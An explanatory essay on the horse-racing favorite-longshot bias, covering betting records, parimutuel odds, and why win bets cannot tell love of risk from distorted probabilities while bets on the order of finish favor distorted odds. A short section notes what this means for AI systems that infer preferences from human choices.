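# Separating human risk attitudes from probability distortion when learning preferences from choices

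## What is longshot overbetting, and what could explain it?

The favorite-longshot bias is the pattern in betting markets that bets on unlikely winners return less per dollar, on average, than bets on likely ones. Horse racing is the best-known case. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) analyzed every horse start in the United States from 1992 to 2001, about 6.4 million starts. People who backed horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61 percent of the money they bet. At 100/1, a winning one-dollar bet returns the stake plus $100. Betting at random lost 23 percent, and always backing the favorite lost 5.5 percent.

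Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about why anyone takes the worse bet. Some think bettors enjoy risk and knowingly pay for it, while others think bettors treat small chances as larger than they are. The dispute also matters to anyone who tries to work out what people want from what they choose, including the designers of AI systems that learn from human choices.

### The record at the track

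The psychologist R. M. Griffith first reported the pattern in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949). He tallied entries and winners at each level of odds, mostly from the 1947 season, and weighted the counts to stand for 1,386 races. If bettors judged horses correctly, the number of winners at given odds, multiplied by what each winning dollar received, would equal the number of entries once he had added back the track's cut. The product was too high for favorites, which won more often than their odds implied, and too low for longshots, which won less often. The two numbers were equal at a winning chance of about 16 percent. Griffith repeated the exercise on races from August 1934, to see whether the poorer bettors of the Depression behaved differently, and found that the numbers were equal at 18 percent. He did not decide whether the effect was an error in judging odds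 or a preference among them, noting that it could be regarded as either.

Snowberg and Wolfers found the same slope in 2.7 million Australian starts and 380,000 British ones. Bookmakers set the odds in the British data, while in Australia they compete with a state-run pool, so the bias does not depend on a single betting system.

Hong Kong is the best-documented exception. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, applied the methods of the American studies there and found that bettors appeared risk-neutral or risk-averse. They also noted that far more money was bet on each race than in North America. Schnytzer and Luppi, in *Painful Regret and Elation at the Track*, likewise found no bias in Hong Kong. Bettors there did show loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains, so the absence of longshot bias is evidently not due to a general lack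 of psychological quirks. The Australian evidence is mixed too. Schnytzer and Westreich (2011), in *Information and Attitudes to Risk at the Track*, point to at least one large market there with no bias or a reversed one.

Even within the United States, the pattern varies from track to track. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, calculated that a dollar bet returned 85 cents on average at odds of 1/1 and 63 cents at 30/1, but at some tracks favorites and longshots returned about the same. A trait that all people share cannot by itself explain differences between tracks, but it could be part of the explanation if local conditions mask its effect at some tracks and amplify it at others.

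### How a betting pool sets the odds

At American tracks, bettors set the odds through a parimutuel pool. All the money bet on which horse will finish first (win bets) goes into one pool. The track keeps a fraction t, called its take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, in proportion to their stakes. If the winning horse attracted a share s of the pool, each dollar bet on it receives (1 − t)/s. *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences* (Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues, 2019) starts from this formula. The odds are the payout per dollar minus the returned dollar.

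In a hypothetical race, bettors stake a total of $10,000 and the track takes 15 percent, which leaves $8,500 to pay out. They have bet $4,250 on the favorite, so each dollar on it would return $2 if it won, which makes its odds 1/1. They have bet $170 on a longshot, so each dollar on it would return $50 if it won, which makes its odds 49/1. If the favorite really has a 45 percent chance of winning and the longshot a 1 percent chance, a dollar bet returns an average of 90 cents on the favorite (0.45 × $2) and 50 cents on the longshot (0.01 × $50).

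For a horse with winning chance p, the average return on a dollar is p(1 − t)/s. This return is the same for every horse only when each horse's share of the pool equals its chance of winning, a condition that Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, calls strong efficiency. Every dollar bet would then return 85 cents on average. In the invented race, however, the longshot holds 1.7 percent of the pool with a 1 percent chance of winning, and the favorite holds 42.5 percent with a 45 percent chance. The arithmetic of the pool cannot explain why bettors put $170 rather than $100 on the longshot, so the explanation has to come from the bettors themselves.

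### Bending the money or bending the chances

The standard economic model of choice under risk is expected utility. In this model, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, then picks the gamble with the highest total. Utility measures how much an amount of money matters to that person. Economists usually assume that the utility curve bends downward, meaning each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, so the person avoids risk. If the curve bends upward (is convex), the person seeks risk. This bend is called utility curvature.

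The invented race shows roughly how much curvature the bias requires. If losing the stake has zero utility, a bettor finds the two horses equally attractive when 0.01 × u($50) = 0.45 × u($2), so $50 must have 45 times the utility of $2 although it is only 25 times as much money. The function u(x) = x^1.18 has about that much curvature. Meyer and Hundtofte (2023), in *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect*, estimated a similar exponent, 1.178, by fitting a curve of this form to about 126,000 British races, with curvature as the only departure from valuing bets at their average payoff.

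The alternative is to leave the amounts of money unchanged and transform the probabilities. A weighting function w(p) converts a probability p into the weight it carries in a choice, whatever the reason for the difference between the two. *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) replaced probabilities with such weights, which it described as mostly lower than the probabilities, but higher when the probabilities are small.

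*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives a pair of choices that utility curvature alone cannot explain. Someone might prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, but also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. The first choice requires the utility of $100,000 to be more than half that of $300,000, and the second requires it to be less than half, so no utility function permits both. The pair makes sense if the person gives almost the same weight to one chance in a million as to two.

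Prelec's formula is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 the weight would equal the probability, and smaller values of α distort more. Whatever the value of α, the curve crosses the line of undistorted probabilities at 1/e, or about 0.37. Chances below that point get too much weight and chances above it too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used a different formula with a similar shape:

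w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

For gains, they estimated γ at about 0.61.

Prelec plots his function for small probabilities with α = 0.65. At that value, the longshot's 1 percent chance gets a weight of exp(−(−ln 0.01)^0.65) = exp(−2.70), or about 0.067. The Tversky-Kahneman formula gives 0.055. Racetrack betting can be explained with much less distortion. Snowberg and Wolfers found that α = 0.928 fits the American win bets well. That gives a 1 percent chance a weight of 0.016, close to the longshot's share of the pool in the invented race.

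### Why an outcome's rank can matter

A win bet has only two outcomes, so a single probability weight nearly determines its value. Gambles with several prizes need a further rule for assigning weights. One ticket might offer a 1 percent chance of $1,000 and a separate 1 percent chance of $999, while a second offers a 2 percent chance of $1,000. If each 1 percent chance received its own weight of 0.067, the first ticket's chances would have a total weight of about 0.13, but the second's would have a weight of only 0.088. A person who weighted chances this way would pay more for the first ticket, although the second is at least as good in every respect.

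Tversky and Kahneman avoid this result with rank dependence, which they credit to Quiggin and Schmeidler. An outcome's weight depends on its place among the outcomes from best to worst. If the best outcome has probability p and the next best has probability q, the best gets weight w(p) and the next gets w(p + q) − w(p). On the ticket with two prizes, the $1,000 gets 0.067 and the $999 gets 0.088 − 0.067, or 0.021. The ticket is now worth slightly less than the plain one, as it should be. But a 1 percent chance of the best outcome gets about three times as much weight as a 1 percent chance of the second-best outcome. Prelec explains the rule intuitively by saying that the holder has a chance p + q of getting at least the smaller prize, and a chance p of getting the difference on top. Tversky and Kahneman apply the rule to gains and losses separately, with a weighting function for each.

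### Four reasons for the same bet

Suppose that four people each put a dollar on the 49/1 horse, which wins one time in a hundred.

Ana knows the horse's chances. She bets because $50 would pay for a day out that she badly wants, so she values it at more than a hundred times the dollar in her hand. Convex utility describes this taste for large payoffs. Snowberg and Wolfers show that the thrill of winning, including the pleasure of boasting about a big win, has the same effect as convex utility if it grows fast enough with the payoff. Whelan doubts that many people are like Ana. He points out that people who love risk should not buy insurance, and that they could bet on coin tosses among themselves without paying a track. Overweighting small chances fits insurance buying better, because the accidents people insure against are also unlikely.

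Ben knows the chances too, and to him a dollar is worth the same whether it is his first or his fiftieth. But he cares about how the chances are spread, and would give up some of the average return for a small chance of a result far better than the usual one. If the prize doubled while the chance stayed at 1 percent, the bet would be worth twice as much to Ben, but more than twice as much to Ana. Chiappori and colleagues assume that bettors act on the true chances, so the weighting they estimate counts as a preference like Ben's. Rablen (2023) also interprets the usual shape of the weighting function as a preference, and traces it partly to loss aversion.

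Carla wants only to make money, but she wrongly believes the horse wins one time in forty. If she were right, her dollar would return $1.25 on average. Her false belief is a misperception. Snowberg and Wolfers use "misperceptions" more broadly, for any distortion of the probabilities, and acknowledge in a note that the distortion could also be a preference over types of gambles.

Some American bettors probably get beliefs like Carla's from the track. Green and colleagues collected morning-line odds, the predictions that North American tracks publish before betting starts, and found that horses listed at 30/1 ended up on average at odds longer than 50/1. The favorite-longshot bias was severe at tracks with badly skewed predictions and absent at tracks with accurate ones. Differences in bettors' tastes could explain this pattern only if they varied with the accuracy of each track's predictions,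 which seems unlikely. Morning lines cannot explain the British bias, however, because Green and colleagues know of none outside North America.

Dev knows that the horse has a 1 percent chance of winning, and he too only wants to make money. He makes an evaluation error, which means he misjudges what the bet is worth. The betting card lists payoffs but no probabilities, 49/1 looks attractive next to 3/1 and 5/1, and he never multiplies the payoff by the chance of winning.

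Meyer and Hundtofte have evidence for something close to it. They asked about 2,000 people whether they would bet $10 to win $20 if it rained in Seattle on a certain day, and whether they would bet $10 to win $400 if it rained in Las Vegas. When a bet was the first one people saw, 77 percent accepted Seattle and 68 percent accepted Las Vegas. When it was the second, 57 percent accepted Seattle and 63 percent accepted Las Vegas. The longshot became the more popular bet once people had another payoff to compare it with. The researchers hadn't told these participants the chance of rain, so the comparison may have changed what they believed about the weather. But in a further experiment they gave half of the participants the exact chance, and the bets people had already seen still swayed them, this time toward the likelier bets, which a false belief can hardly explain.

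Economists usually call Ana's and Ben's reasons preferences, and Carla's and Dev's reasons errors. The usual view is that Ana and Ben would still bet after learning the true chance and doing the sum correctly, whereas Carla and Dev would keep their dollar. But all four choices look the same. A weight of 0.025 on a chance of 0.01 describes Ben, Carla and Dev equally well, and a utility function for money with enough curvature can describe all four without any weighting.

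### What a learning system sees

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from their behavior, using an assumed model of how values produce behavior. Engineers use it when they cannot write down what a user wants. A system that watched the four bettors at the window would record the same one-dollar win bet on the 49/1 horse four times, but not the bettors' reasons. More win bets would not reveal their reasons either, since Snowberg and Wolfers showed that curved utility and distorted probabilities can fit such bets equally well.

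The reasons matter once the system acts for these people, for example by placing their bets. Ana and Ben would want it to keep backing longshots. The same policy would lose Carla and Dev an average of 50 cents per dollar, compared with 10 cents if it backed the favorite. If the designers had assumed that people know the odds and evaluate bets correctly, the system would attribute a love of large payoffs to all four and keep backing longshots for Carla and Dev. If they had instead assumed that everyone wants the highest average return, it would treat all four bets as mistakes and stop placing a gamble that Ana and Ben had knowingly chosen.

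## Why can win bets not separate love of risk from distorted odds?

Researchers who study racetrack odds rarely see individual bets. They have the final odds on each horse and the result of the race, so most treat the betting crowd as one typical bettor. Every horse attracts some money, so this bettor must find all the horses in a race equally attractive at the final odds. If one looked better, bettors would put more money on it, and its odds would fall until the advantage disappeared.

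Martin Weitzman used this idea in *Utility Analysis and Group Behavior* (1965). According to Jullien and Salanié's survey *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (2005), he sorted the horses in 12,000 New York races into 257 classes by their odds and counted how often each class won. He assumed that the typical bettor, whom he called Mr. Avmart (short for "average man at the race track"), knew these frequencies, and worked out what utility function would make this bettor indifferent among the classes. The function bent upward over the whole range, from $5 to $500.

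Mukhtar Ali repeated the exercise with 20,247 harness races in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977). His utility curve also bent upward, roughly as x^1.18, which meant that bettors loved risk if they knew each horse's true chances. He then analyzed the same races in Griffith's way, using the odds to measure the chances that bettors saw in each horse. On this reading, bettors underrated the favorite and overrated every other horse. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (2018) that these two calculations foreshadowed the problem of telling preferences from beliefs.

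### Two exact fits

Snowberg and Wolfers put the rival accounts side by side. In the risk-love account, bettors know every horse's chance, and their utility for money can bend in any way. Utility has no natural scale, so Snowberg and Wolfers set losing the bet at 0 and not betting at 1. A bettor who is just willing to back a horse with winning chance p at odds of O/1 then values the bet at exactly 1:

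p × U(O) = 1, so U(O) = 1/p.

In the distorted-odds account, every dollar matters as much as the last, but the bettor gives the chance p a weight w(p). A winning dollar brings back O + 1 dollars, counting the stake, so the bettor is just willing to bet when

w(p) × (O + 1) = 1, so w(p) = 1/(O + 1).

If bets on a 100/1 horse lose 61 percent on average, each dollar bet returns an average of 39 cents. A winning dollar returns $101, so the horse's chance of winning, p, is 0.39/101, or about 0.0039. In the risk-love account, the bettor values the win at 1/p, or about 259, where a risk-neutral bettor would value it at 101. In the distorted-odds account, the bettor values the win at 101 but treats the chance as 1/101, or about 0.0099. Both accounts make the bet 2.56 times as attractive as its average return would justify, and they differ only in whether this factor multiplies the value of the win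 or its chance.

The same arithmetic works at any odds. Snowberg and Wolfers found that bets on horses between 4/1 and 9/1 lose about 18 percent, which gives the first two rows below.

| Odds | Average return | True chance, p | Value of a win if bettors know the odds, 1/p | Value of a win to a risk-neutral bettor, O + 1 | Weight on the chance if utility is linear, 1/(O + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
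| 4/1 | −18% | 0.164 | 6.1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 9/1 | −18% | 0.082 | 12.2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100/1 | −61% | 0.0039 | 259 | 101 | 0.0099 |

These perfect fits are not evidence for either account. At each level of odds, the records contain one number, the share of horses that won. The risk-love account fits that number by adjusting one utility value, and the distorted-odds account fits it by adjusting one probability weight. Both can therefore match any records exactly, as long as horses at longer odds win less often. Another six million starts would make both curves more precise but would not favor either account.

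Each account has a one-parameter formula that fits reasonably well, so we can't choose between them by picking the simpler one. The formula for love of risk is an exponential utility function, which gives the win at 100/1 a value of about 266, close to the 259 in the table. The formula for distorted odds is Prelec's weighting function.

Snowberg and Wolfers give a reason to think linear utility is plausible. Most bettors stake a small part of their wealth, and a smooth utility curve for wealth is nearly straight over that range. This is a good argument against explaining the favorite-longshot bias by people's general utility for wealth. It is a weaker argument against explanations based on pleasures specific to betting, which can be large even when the stake is small.

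### Removing the track's take

The table exaggerates the distortion because its weights include the take, the share of bets that the track keeps. Under the parimutuel formula that Chiappori and colleagues use, the weights 1/(O + 1) in any race add up to 1/(1 − t), where t is the take. With a take of 18 percent, they add up to 1.22, whereas the horses' chances of winning should add up to 1. The 4/1 horse has a 16.4 percent chance and a weight of 20 percent, but the take alone could explain that gap, so bettors need not have misjudged the horse's chance.

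The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by 1 − t, which turns it into the horse's share of the betting pool. With a take of 18 percent, the weight on the 4/1 horse falls to 0.164, its true chance. The weight on the 100/1 horse falls to 0.0081, which is still about twice its true chance. Prelec's formula, with the α of 0.928 that Snowberg and Wolfers estimated, gives the 100/1 horse a weight of 0.0074.

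Correcting for the track's take does not help to choose between love of risk and distorted odds. The take reduces the payout on every horse in a race by the same proportion, so it cannot make one horse more attractive than another. Snowberg and Wolfers, who kept only races with a take between 15 and 22 percent, got similar results with and without the correction.

The track keeps a share of the money bet, which raises the question of why a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs would bet at all. Chiappori and colleagues suggest that such a person might enjoy gambling itself. If the enjoyment is the same whichever horse the person backs, it does not affect which horse they choose or, therefore, the relative odds.

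### Why one prize is not enough

The same problem arises beyond racetracks, with any gamble that pays a single prize x with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose a person ranks such gambles by w(p) × u(x). Raising both factors to the same positive power k raises their product to the power k, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices among these gambles which pair of functions the person uses. This also holds for win bets, where the loser forfeits the stake, as long as losing can be assigned a utility of zero.

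For example, suppose one person knows the odds, loves risk, and values a chance p of winning $x at p × x². Another has linear utility but distorts the odds, and values the same gamble at √p × x. Both must choose between a 4 percent chance of $100 and a 25 percent chance of $36. The first person values the gambles at 400 and 324, and the second values them at 20 and 18. Both choose the $100 gamble, although it pays $4 on average and the other pays $9. They will also agree on every other pair of one-prize gambles, because the second person's values are always the square roots of the first's. A third person, who values gambles at p^0.75 × x^1.5, will make the same choices too, but loves risk less than the first person and distorts the odds less than the second.

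This ambiguity would remain even if we had observed someone's choices among all possible one-prize gambles. Racetrack averages are less informative, because they pair each level of odds O with a single winning chance p. An analyst can choose any increasing weighting function w and fit the averages exactly by setting U(O) = 1/w(p).

A gamble with two prizes separates love of risk from distorted odds, because its value is a sum, and raising each term to a power is not the same as raising the sum to that power.

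### Thrills, boasts and lopsided payoffs

Risk love covers several motives, and win bets cannot separate those from one another either. In Snowberg and Wolfers's formula, the thrill of winning or boasting is an extra pleasure b, on top of the utility y that a bettor with wealth W gets from money. A one-dollar bet at odds of O/1 is worth

p × [y(W + O) + b(O)] + (1 − p) × y(W − 1).

Win bets show only the combined pleasure of the money and the glory of winning. The value of 259 for a win at 100/1 might come entirely from a love of large sums, or it might be 101 for the money and 158 for the glory. Snowberg and Wolfers add that the same holds if bettors enjoy simply buying a longshot ticket.

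Joseph Golec and Maurry Tamarkin proposed another motive in *Bettors Love Skewness, Not Risk, at the Horse Track* (1998). Skewness measures how lopsided a gamble is. A longshot bet is highly skewed, because it usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot. Golec and Tamarkin noticed that simple convex utility functions gave strong favorites too small a chance of winning, so they fitted a more flexible curve, which Jullien and Salanié report as

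u(R) = −0.071 + 0.076R − 0.004R² + 0.0002R³,

where R is the odds. The negative squared term represents a dislike of variance, and the positive cubed term represents a taste for skewness. The curve bends downward until about 7/1 and upward after that, so a bettor with this utility function avoids risk among favorites and seeks it among longshots.

A taste for skewness of this kind may describe bettors better than a uniform love of risk. But it is still a utility function for money, and the general curve U(O) = 1/p already allows for it. A probability weighting function with linear utility can fit the same prices.

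Jullien and Salanié object that models in which the thrill of betting varies from horse to horse explain too much, because there is little independent evidence about how the thrill would depend on the odds, and a researcher can choose whatever pattern makes the model fit. But a probability weighting function is just as flexible if a researcher may choose its value at every level of odds.

Distorted odds can also have several sources. Robert Henery suggested in 1985 that bettors disregard a constant share of their losing bets. Snowberg and Wolfers mention that bettors might do this because they blame a loss on unusual conditions. Longshots lose more often, so disregarding losses improves their apparent record the most.

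### Two attempts with win bets alone

Averages over many races hide some useful variation. Ali pointed out that a 3/1 horse may be the favorite in one race and the third favorite in another, with different chances of winning. In the journal version of their paper, *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers acknowledge that comparing the sets of bets available in different races could in theory separate love of risk from distorted odds.

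Jullien and Salanié (2000), in *Estimating Preferences under Risk*, used 34,443 British races to estimate bettors' utility function. For each candidate function, two conditions determined every horse's chance of winning. Bettors had to be indifferent among all the horses in a race, and those horses' chances had to add up to 1. Jullien and Salanié then looked for the function that made the actual winners most likely.

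Consider an invented race with odds of 1/1, 3/1 and 3/1 and no take. If bettors value a bet at p × (O + 1), the horses' chances must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If bettors love risk and value it at p × (O + 1)², the chances must be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If they instead distort the chances and value it at √p × (O + 1), the result is the same 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. So comparing races can reveal a weighting function like Prelec's, which is not a simple power of p, but it cannot distinguish functions that differ only by a common power.

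Jullien and Salanié assumed exponential utility, which left only one version from each set of equivalent accounts. This works because, if losing is worth zero, raising an exponential utility function to a power gives a function that is no longer exponential. They also assumed that all bettors were alike, knew the true chances, and each bet the same amount on one horse in every race.

Under these assumptions, they found that bettors were moderately risk-loving. They then added rank-dependent weights, which in a win bet means giving the win a weight of w(p) and the loss a weight of 1 − w(p). With two of the three weighting formulas they tried, the new model fitted no better than expected utility. Prelec's formula fitted better, but the estimated weights were close to the true chances. If anything, the curves bent slightly in the wrong direction to explain longshot betting.

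The result changed when they gave losses a separate weighting function, as Tversky and Kahneman's theory allows. The weights on winning stayed close to the true chances, but bettors overweighted the chance of losing. This overweighting was greatest when the chance of losing was about 20 percent and disappeared as losing became certain. It was therefore larger for a favorite than for a horse that almost always loses, so bettors would back the favorite only if its average return was better. This version fitted the data clearly better than expected utility, and Snowberg and Wolfers count the study as support for explanations based on perception.

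That reading is less certain than it seems. In their later survey, Jullien and Salanié simplify their estimates by treating utility as linear and the weights on winning as accurate. The weights on losing are then mathematically equivalent to a thrill that grows as the horse becomes less likely to win, and they say nothing in the data can distinguish the two. They also concede that using one exponential curve for gains and losses ruled out loss aversion, and that the data contain too little information to examine the utility function more closely.

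Even the weak results for rank-dependent weights may be particular to those British races. Charpin examined French bets from 2013 to 2015, partly to see whether the British results would hold elsewhere. Both rank-dependent weighting and the version with separate weights for losses explained the French bets better than expected utility did.

Like Jullien and Salanié, Amit Gandhi used only the prices of win bets in his unpublished manuscript *Rational Expectations at the Racetrack* (2007), but he reached the opposite conclusion. His results favored preferences over misperceptions. According to Snowberg and Wolfers, the computations were so demanding that both studies had to assume particular mathematical formulas. Neither conclusion is reliable unless those formulas are right, and win bets offer little means of checking them. Gandhi later favored a different explanation. *Does Belief Heterogeneity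 Explain Asset Prices* (Gandhi and Serrano-Padial, 2012) found that disagreement among bettors fitted the odds better than either love of risk or prospect theory. Snowberg and Wolfers still modeled a single typical bettor but were unwilling to assume a formula, so they turned to bets on the order of finish.

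## What do bets on the order of finish show?

American tracks also sell exotic bets, which depend on more than the winner. To win an exacta, a bettor must pick the first two horses in order. A quinella requires the first two in either order, and a trifecta requires the first three in order. Each type of bet has its own pool.

Snowberg and Wolfers used these bets to choose between the risk-love and distorted-odds accounts, which fit win bets equally well. They estimated the utility curve and the weighting curve from win bets alone, then used each to predict the odds on exotic bets. An account that correctly describes how bettors choose should predict the odds in every pool. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that people's reactions to simple gambles should reveal how they will react to complicated ones.

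The two accounts make different predictions even for horses with moderate odds. Win bets lose about 18 percent at any odds between 4/1 and 9/1, which under the distorted-odds account implies that bettors judge the chances of a 4/1 horse about as accurately as those of a 9/1 horse. An exacta on the two should therefore return about the same in either order. Under the risk-love account, bettors should accept a lower average return on the exacta with the 9/1 horse first, because it is the riskier bet.

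### Two formulas for the exacta

An exacta bet picks one horse, A, to win and another, B, to come second. A wins with probability p_A. If A wins, B comes second with probability p_B|A. The exacta therefore wins with probability p_A × p_B|A, and its odds are E.

In the risk-love account, a bettor who is just willing to buy the exacta values it at 1, the same as not betting:

p_A × p_B|A × U(E) = 1.

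The win bets have already linked chances to odds through p = 1/U(O). Let O_A be the win odds on A, and let O_B|A be the odds at which the bettor would just be willing to back B for second place once A had won. Substituting for both chances gives

E = U⁻¹(U(O_A) × U(O_B|A)),

where U⁻¹ is the utility function in reverse, which turns a utility back into odds.

In the distorted-odds account, the bettor weights the two chances and values money at face value:

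w(p_A) × w(p_B|A) × (E + 1) = 1.

The win bets link weights to odds through w(p) = 1/(O + 1), so

E = (O_A + 1)(O_B|A + 1) − 1.

This is the payoff from rolling over a bet. A $1 bet on A at 4/1 returns $5, and betting that $5 on B at 7/1 returns $40, so the combined odds are 39/1.

For a trifecta, both formulas gain a third factor, for the horse in third place. A quinella wins if the two chosen horses finish first and second in either order, so Snowberg and Wolfers add the chances of the two orders in the risk-love account and their weights in the distorted-odds account.

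### The race for second place

Nobody sells a bet on B to come second once A has won, so O_B|A has to come from an estimate. Snowberg and Wolfers used a formula that David Harville published in 1973. It treats the contest for second place as a new race without the winner, in which the other horses keep their relative chances:

p_B|A = p_B / (1 − p_A).

If A has a 20 percent chance of winning and B has a 10 percent chance, B's chance of coming second if A wins is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5 percent. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) applies the same reasoning to third and fourth place. In the distorted-odds account, Snowberg and Wolfers use the bettor's weights in the formula instead of the true chances.

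Without the track's take, odds of 4/1 on horse A and 9/1 on horse B mean that bettors give them weights of 0.20 and 0.10. If A wins, the formula gives B a weight of 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, for coming second. That corresponds to odds of 7/1, so the exacta should pay 5 × 8 − 1, or 39/1. If B wins, the weight on A coming second is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.222. That corresponds to odds of 3.5/1, so the exacta should pay 10 × 4.5 − 1, or 44/1. The quinella covers both orders, so its weight is 1/40 + 1/45 and its odds are about 20/1.

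Snowberg and Wolfers report average odds of 39/1, 44/1 and 20/1 for such horses, adjusted slightly to exclude the take. The risk-love formula does worse, predicting exacta odds of about 33/1 and 36/1 with the exponential utility function they fitted to win bets. People who loved risk that much would bet more on these exactas and drive the odds down.

Harville's formula is only an approximation. For example, a strong favorite that fails to win may have been injured during the race, which would also make it unlikely to come second. In the working-paper version of their study, Snowberg and Wolfers tested the formula by regressing whether a horse came second on the chance that the formula gave it. If the formula were accurate, the coefficient would be 1. The estimate was 0.79, so horses' real chances of coming second varied less from horse to horse than the formula implied. Adding detailed information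 about the odds of both horses raised the share of variance explained only slightly, from 7.8 to 8.1 percent.

They therefore ran the main comparison twice, first using the formula and then using how often horses at given odds actually finished second to winners at given odds.

### How close the predictions came

To compare predictions across bets, Snowberg and Wolfers converted odds of E to 1 into the price, 1/(E + 1), of a contract that pays $1 if the bet wins. The errors below are average absolute differences between predicted and actual prices, as a percentage of the actual price.

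| | Exactas | Quinellas | Trifectas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 197,551 | 70,169 | 137,756 |
| Risk-love error, with Harville's formula | 34.3% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Distorted-odds error, with Harville's formula | 28.0% | 36.3% | 57.4% |
| Bets for which distorted odds came closer | 57.9% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Risk-love error, without the formula | 33.7% | 37.7% | 98.0% |
| Distorted-odds error, without the formula | 24.4% | 33.8% | 49.0% |
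| Bets for which distorted odds came closer | 57.1% | 51.3% | 69.6% |

The distorted-odds account does better in every comparison, with or without Harville's formula. Snowberg and Wolfers also got this result when they gave more weight to larger pools, left out bets with very long predicted odds, or compared odds instead of prices.

The size of the lead varies, though. Without Harville's formula, the distorted-odds account came closer for only 51.3 percent of quinellas. The sample is so large that chance cannot explain even this small lead, but the account's average error of 34 percent still leaves a lot unexplained. Trifectas separate the accounts most clearly because they have the smallest chances of winning, so a love of risk estimated from win bets has the largest effect on their predicted prices. Data are also scarcest for these bets. Too few horses start at odds beyond 200/1 to estimate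 the curves there, so Snowberg and Wolfers could not price bets with longer odds than that.

Neither account fits well at long odds. In about 70 percent of the exacta data, both horses had odds shorter than 10/1, and the distorted-odds account reduced the error for these bets by 16.8 percent on average. When the horses had longer odds, neither account explained clear patterns in the prices, and the risk-love account fit some combinations better. So the best evidence for distorted odds comes from horses that are not longshots. It shows that bettors pay less for an exacta on two such horses than for a bet on a single horse with the same small chance of winning.

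The data are also limited because the records give payoffs only for winning combinations, so an unlikely exacta enters the sample only when it wins. Complete odds are available for exotic bets on harness races in Finland and Sweden, and there too the distorted-odds account explains the odds better than love of risk does.

### Why the risk-love account picks the wrong horse

Snowberg and Wolfers ran a stricter test on races for which they had both exacta and quinella payoffs. If A and B took the first two places, the chance that A won is the chance of the A-then-B exacta divided by the chance of the quinella. Both chances can be calculated from the odds, so the test needs no assumption about the race for second place.

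Snowberg and Wolfers tested each account's predictions of whether the favorite of the two horses would finish in front. Using data from 60,288 races, they regressed the actual result on the probability each account predicted. Accurate predictions would produce a coefficient of 1. The coefficient was 0.63 for the distorted-odds account and −0.59 for the risk-love account. The higher the probability the risk-love account predicted for the favorite, the less often the favorite finished in front.

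The 4/1 and 9/1 horses show how this happens. The exacta with A first and B second pays 39/1. Horses at 39/1 win about one race in 54, once the take is left out. The risk-love account assumes that bettors accept the same odds for the same chance in every pool, so it also gives the exacta a chance of one in 54, or about 0.018. The actual chance was closer to 0.025. The account's estimate for the 20/1 quinella, about 0.046, is more accurate because horses at 20/1 return close to the average for all bets. Dividing 0.018 by 0.046 gives A a 40 percent chance of having beaten B, although A is the better horse and actually finishes in front about 60 percent of the time.

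If B wins instead, the recorded exacta is the one that paid 44/1. Under the risk-love account, this bet had an even smaller chance of winning, which implies that B had only a 35 percent chance of beating A. A's implied chance of beating B is therefore 65 percent in the races that A lost and 40 percent in the races that A won.

The predictions can follow the result in this way only because the records omit the losing exacta. If the odds on both exactas were available for every race, an analyst could make one prediction per race, and the negative coefficient might disappear. But the risk-love account would still be inconsistent. The two exactas together cover the same results as the quinella, so their chances should add up to the quinella's. According to the risk-love account, they add up to about 0.034, well short of the quinella's 0.046. The weights in the distorted-odds account add up to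 0.047, close to the 1/21, or 0.048, implied by the quinella's odds. Treating these weights as chances gives A about a 53 percent chance of beating B, which is lower than the true figure but correctly above 50 percent.

The signs of both coefficients stayed the same when Snowberg and Wolfers compared only races in which the two horses had similar win odds and the quinella had similar odds. The two accounts agree when the horses' odds are very unequal. If a 1/1 horse and a 100/1 horse fill the first two places, both correctly predict that the 1/1 horse won, but such finishes are too rare to affect the result.

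### Two small steps or one long shot

The distorted-odds formula assumes that bettors weight A's chance of winning, separately weight B's chance of coming second, and multiply the two weights. This assumption is independent of how much they distort the chances. They could instead work out the exacta's overall chance first and weight that. Economists call this first step reducing a compound lottery, which means replacing a gamble that has several stages with a single one that has the same overall chances and payoffs.

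If bettors reduced exactas in this way, the distorted-odds account would predict the same odds as the risk-love account. Both accounts match the win bets perfectly, so both predict odds of 39/1 for a horse with a one-in-54 chance. A bettor who weights overall chances and a bettor who loves risk would each treat an exacta with a one-in-54 chance like that horse. The exotic bets can separate the two accounts only because Snowberg and Wolfers assumed that bettors who distort the odds weight each stage separately.

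Under Prelec's weighting function, with the α of 0.928 that fits the win bets, the value of an exacta depends on whether a bettor weights its two stages separately or together. The function gives a 20 percent chance a weight of 0.211 and a 12.5 percent chance a weight of 0.139, which multiply to 0.029. Weighting the overall 2.5 percent chance directly gives 0.035. The single small chance gains more from overweighting than the two moderate chances do, so a bettor who reduced the exacta to its overall chance would pay more for it. The two methods always agree only if the weighting function is a power of p.

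The results therefore count against the idea that a bet's overall chance and payoff determine how attractive it is, not just against love of risk. Convex utility, the thrill of boasting about a big win, a taste for skewed payoffs, and probability weighting applied to overall chances all rely on this idea, and all fail if the same curve has to explain both win bets and exotic bets. Charpin (2017), in *Testing Models of Decision under Risk*, takes the study as evidence that prospect theory describes bettors better than expected utility. That conclusion depends on bettors treating the stages separately, because prospect theory applied to the overall chance of an exacta would also fail.

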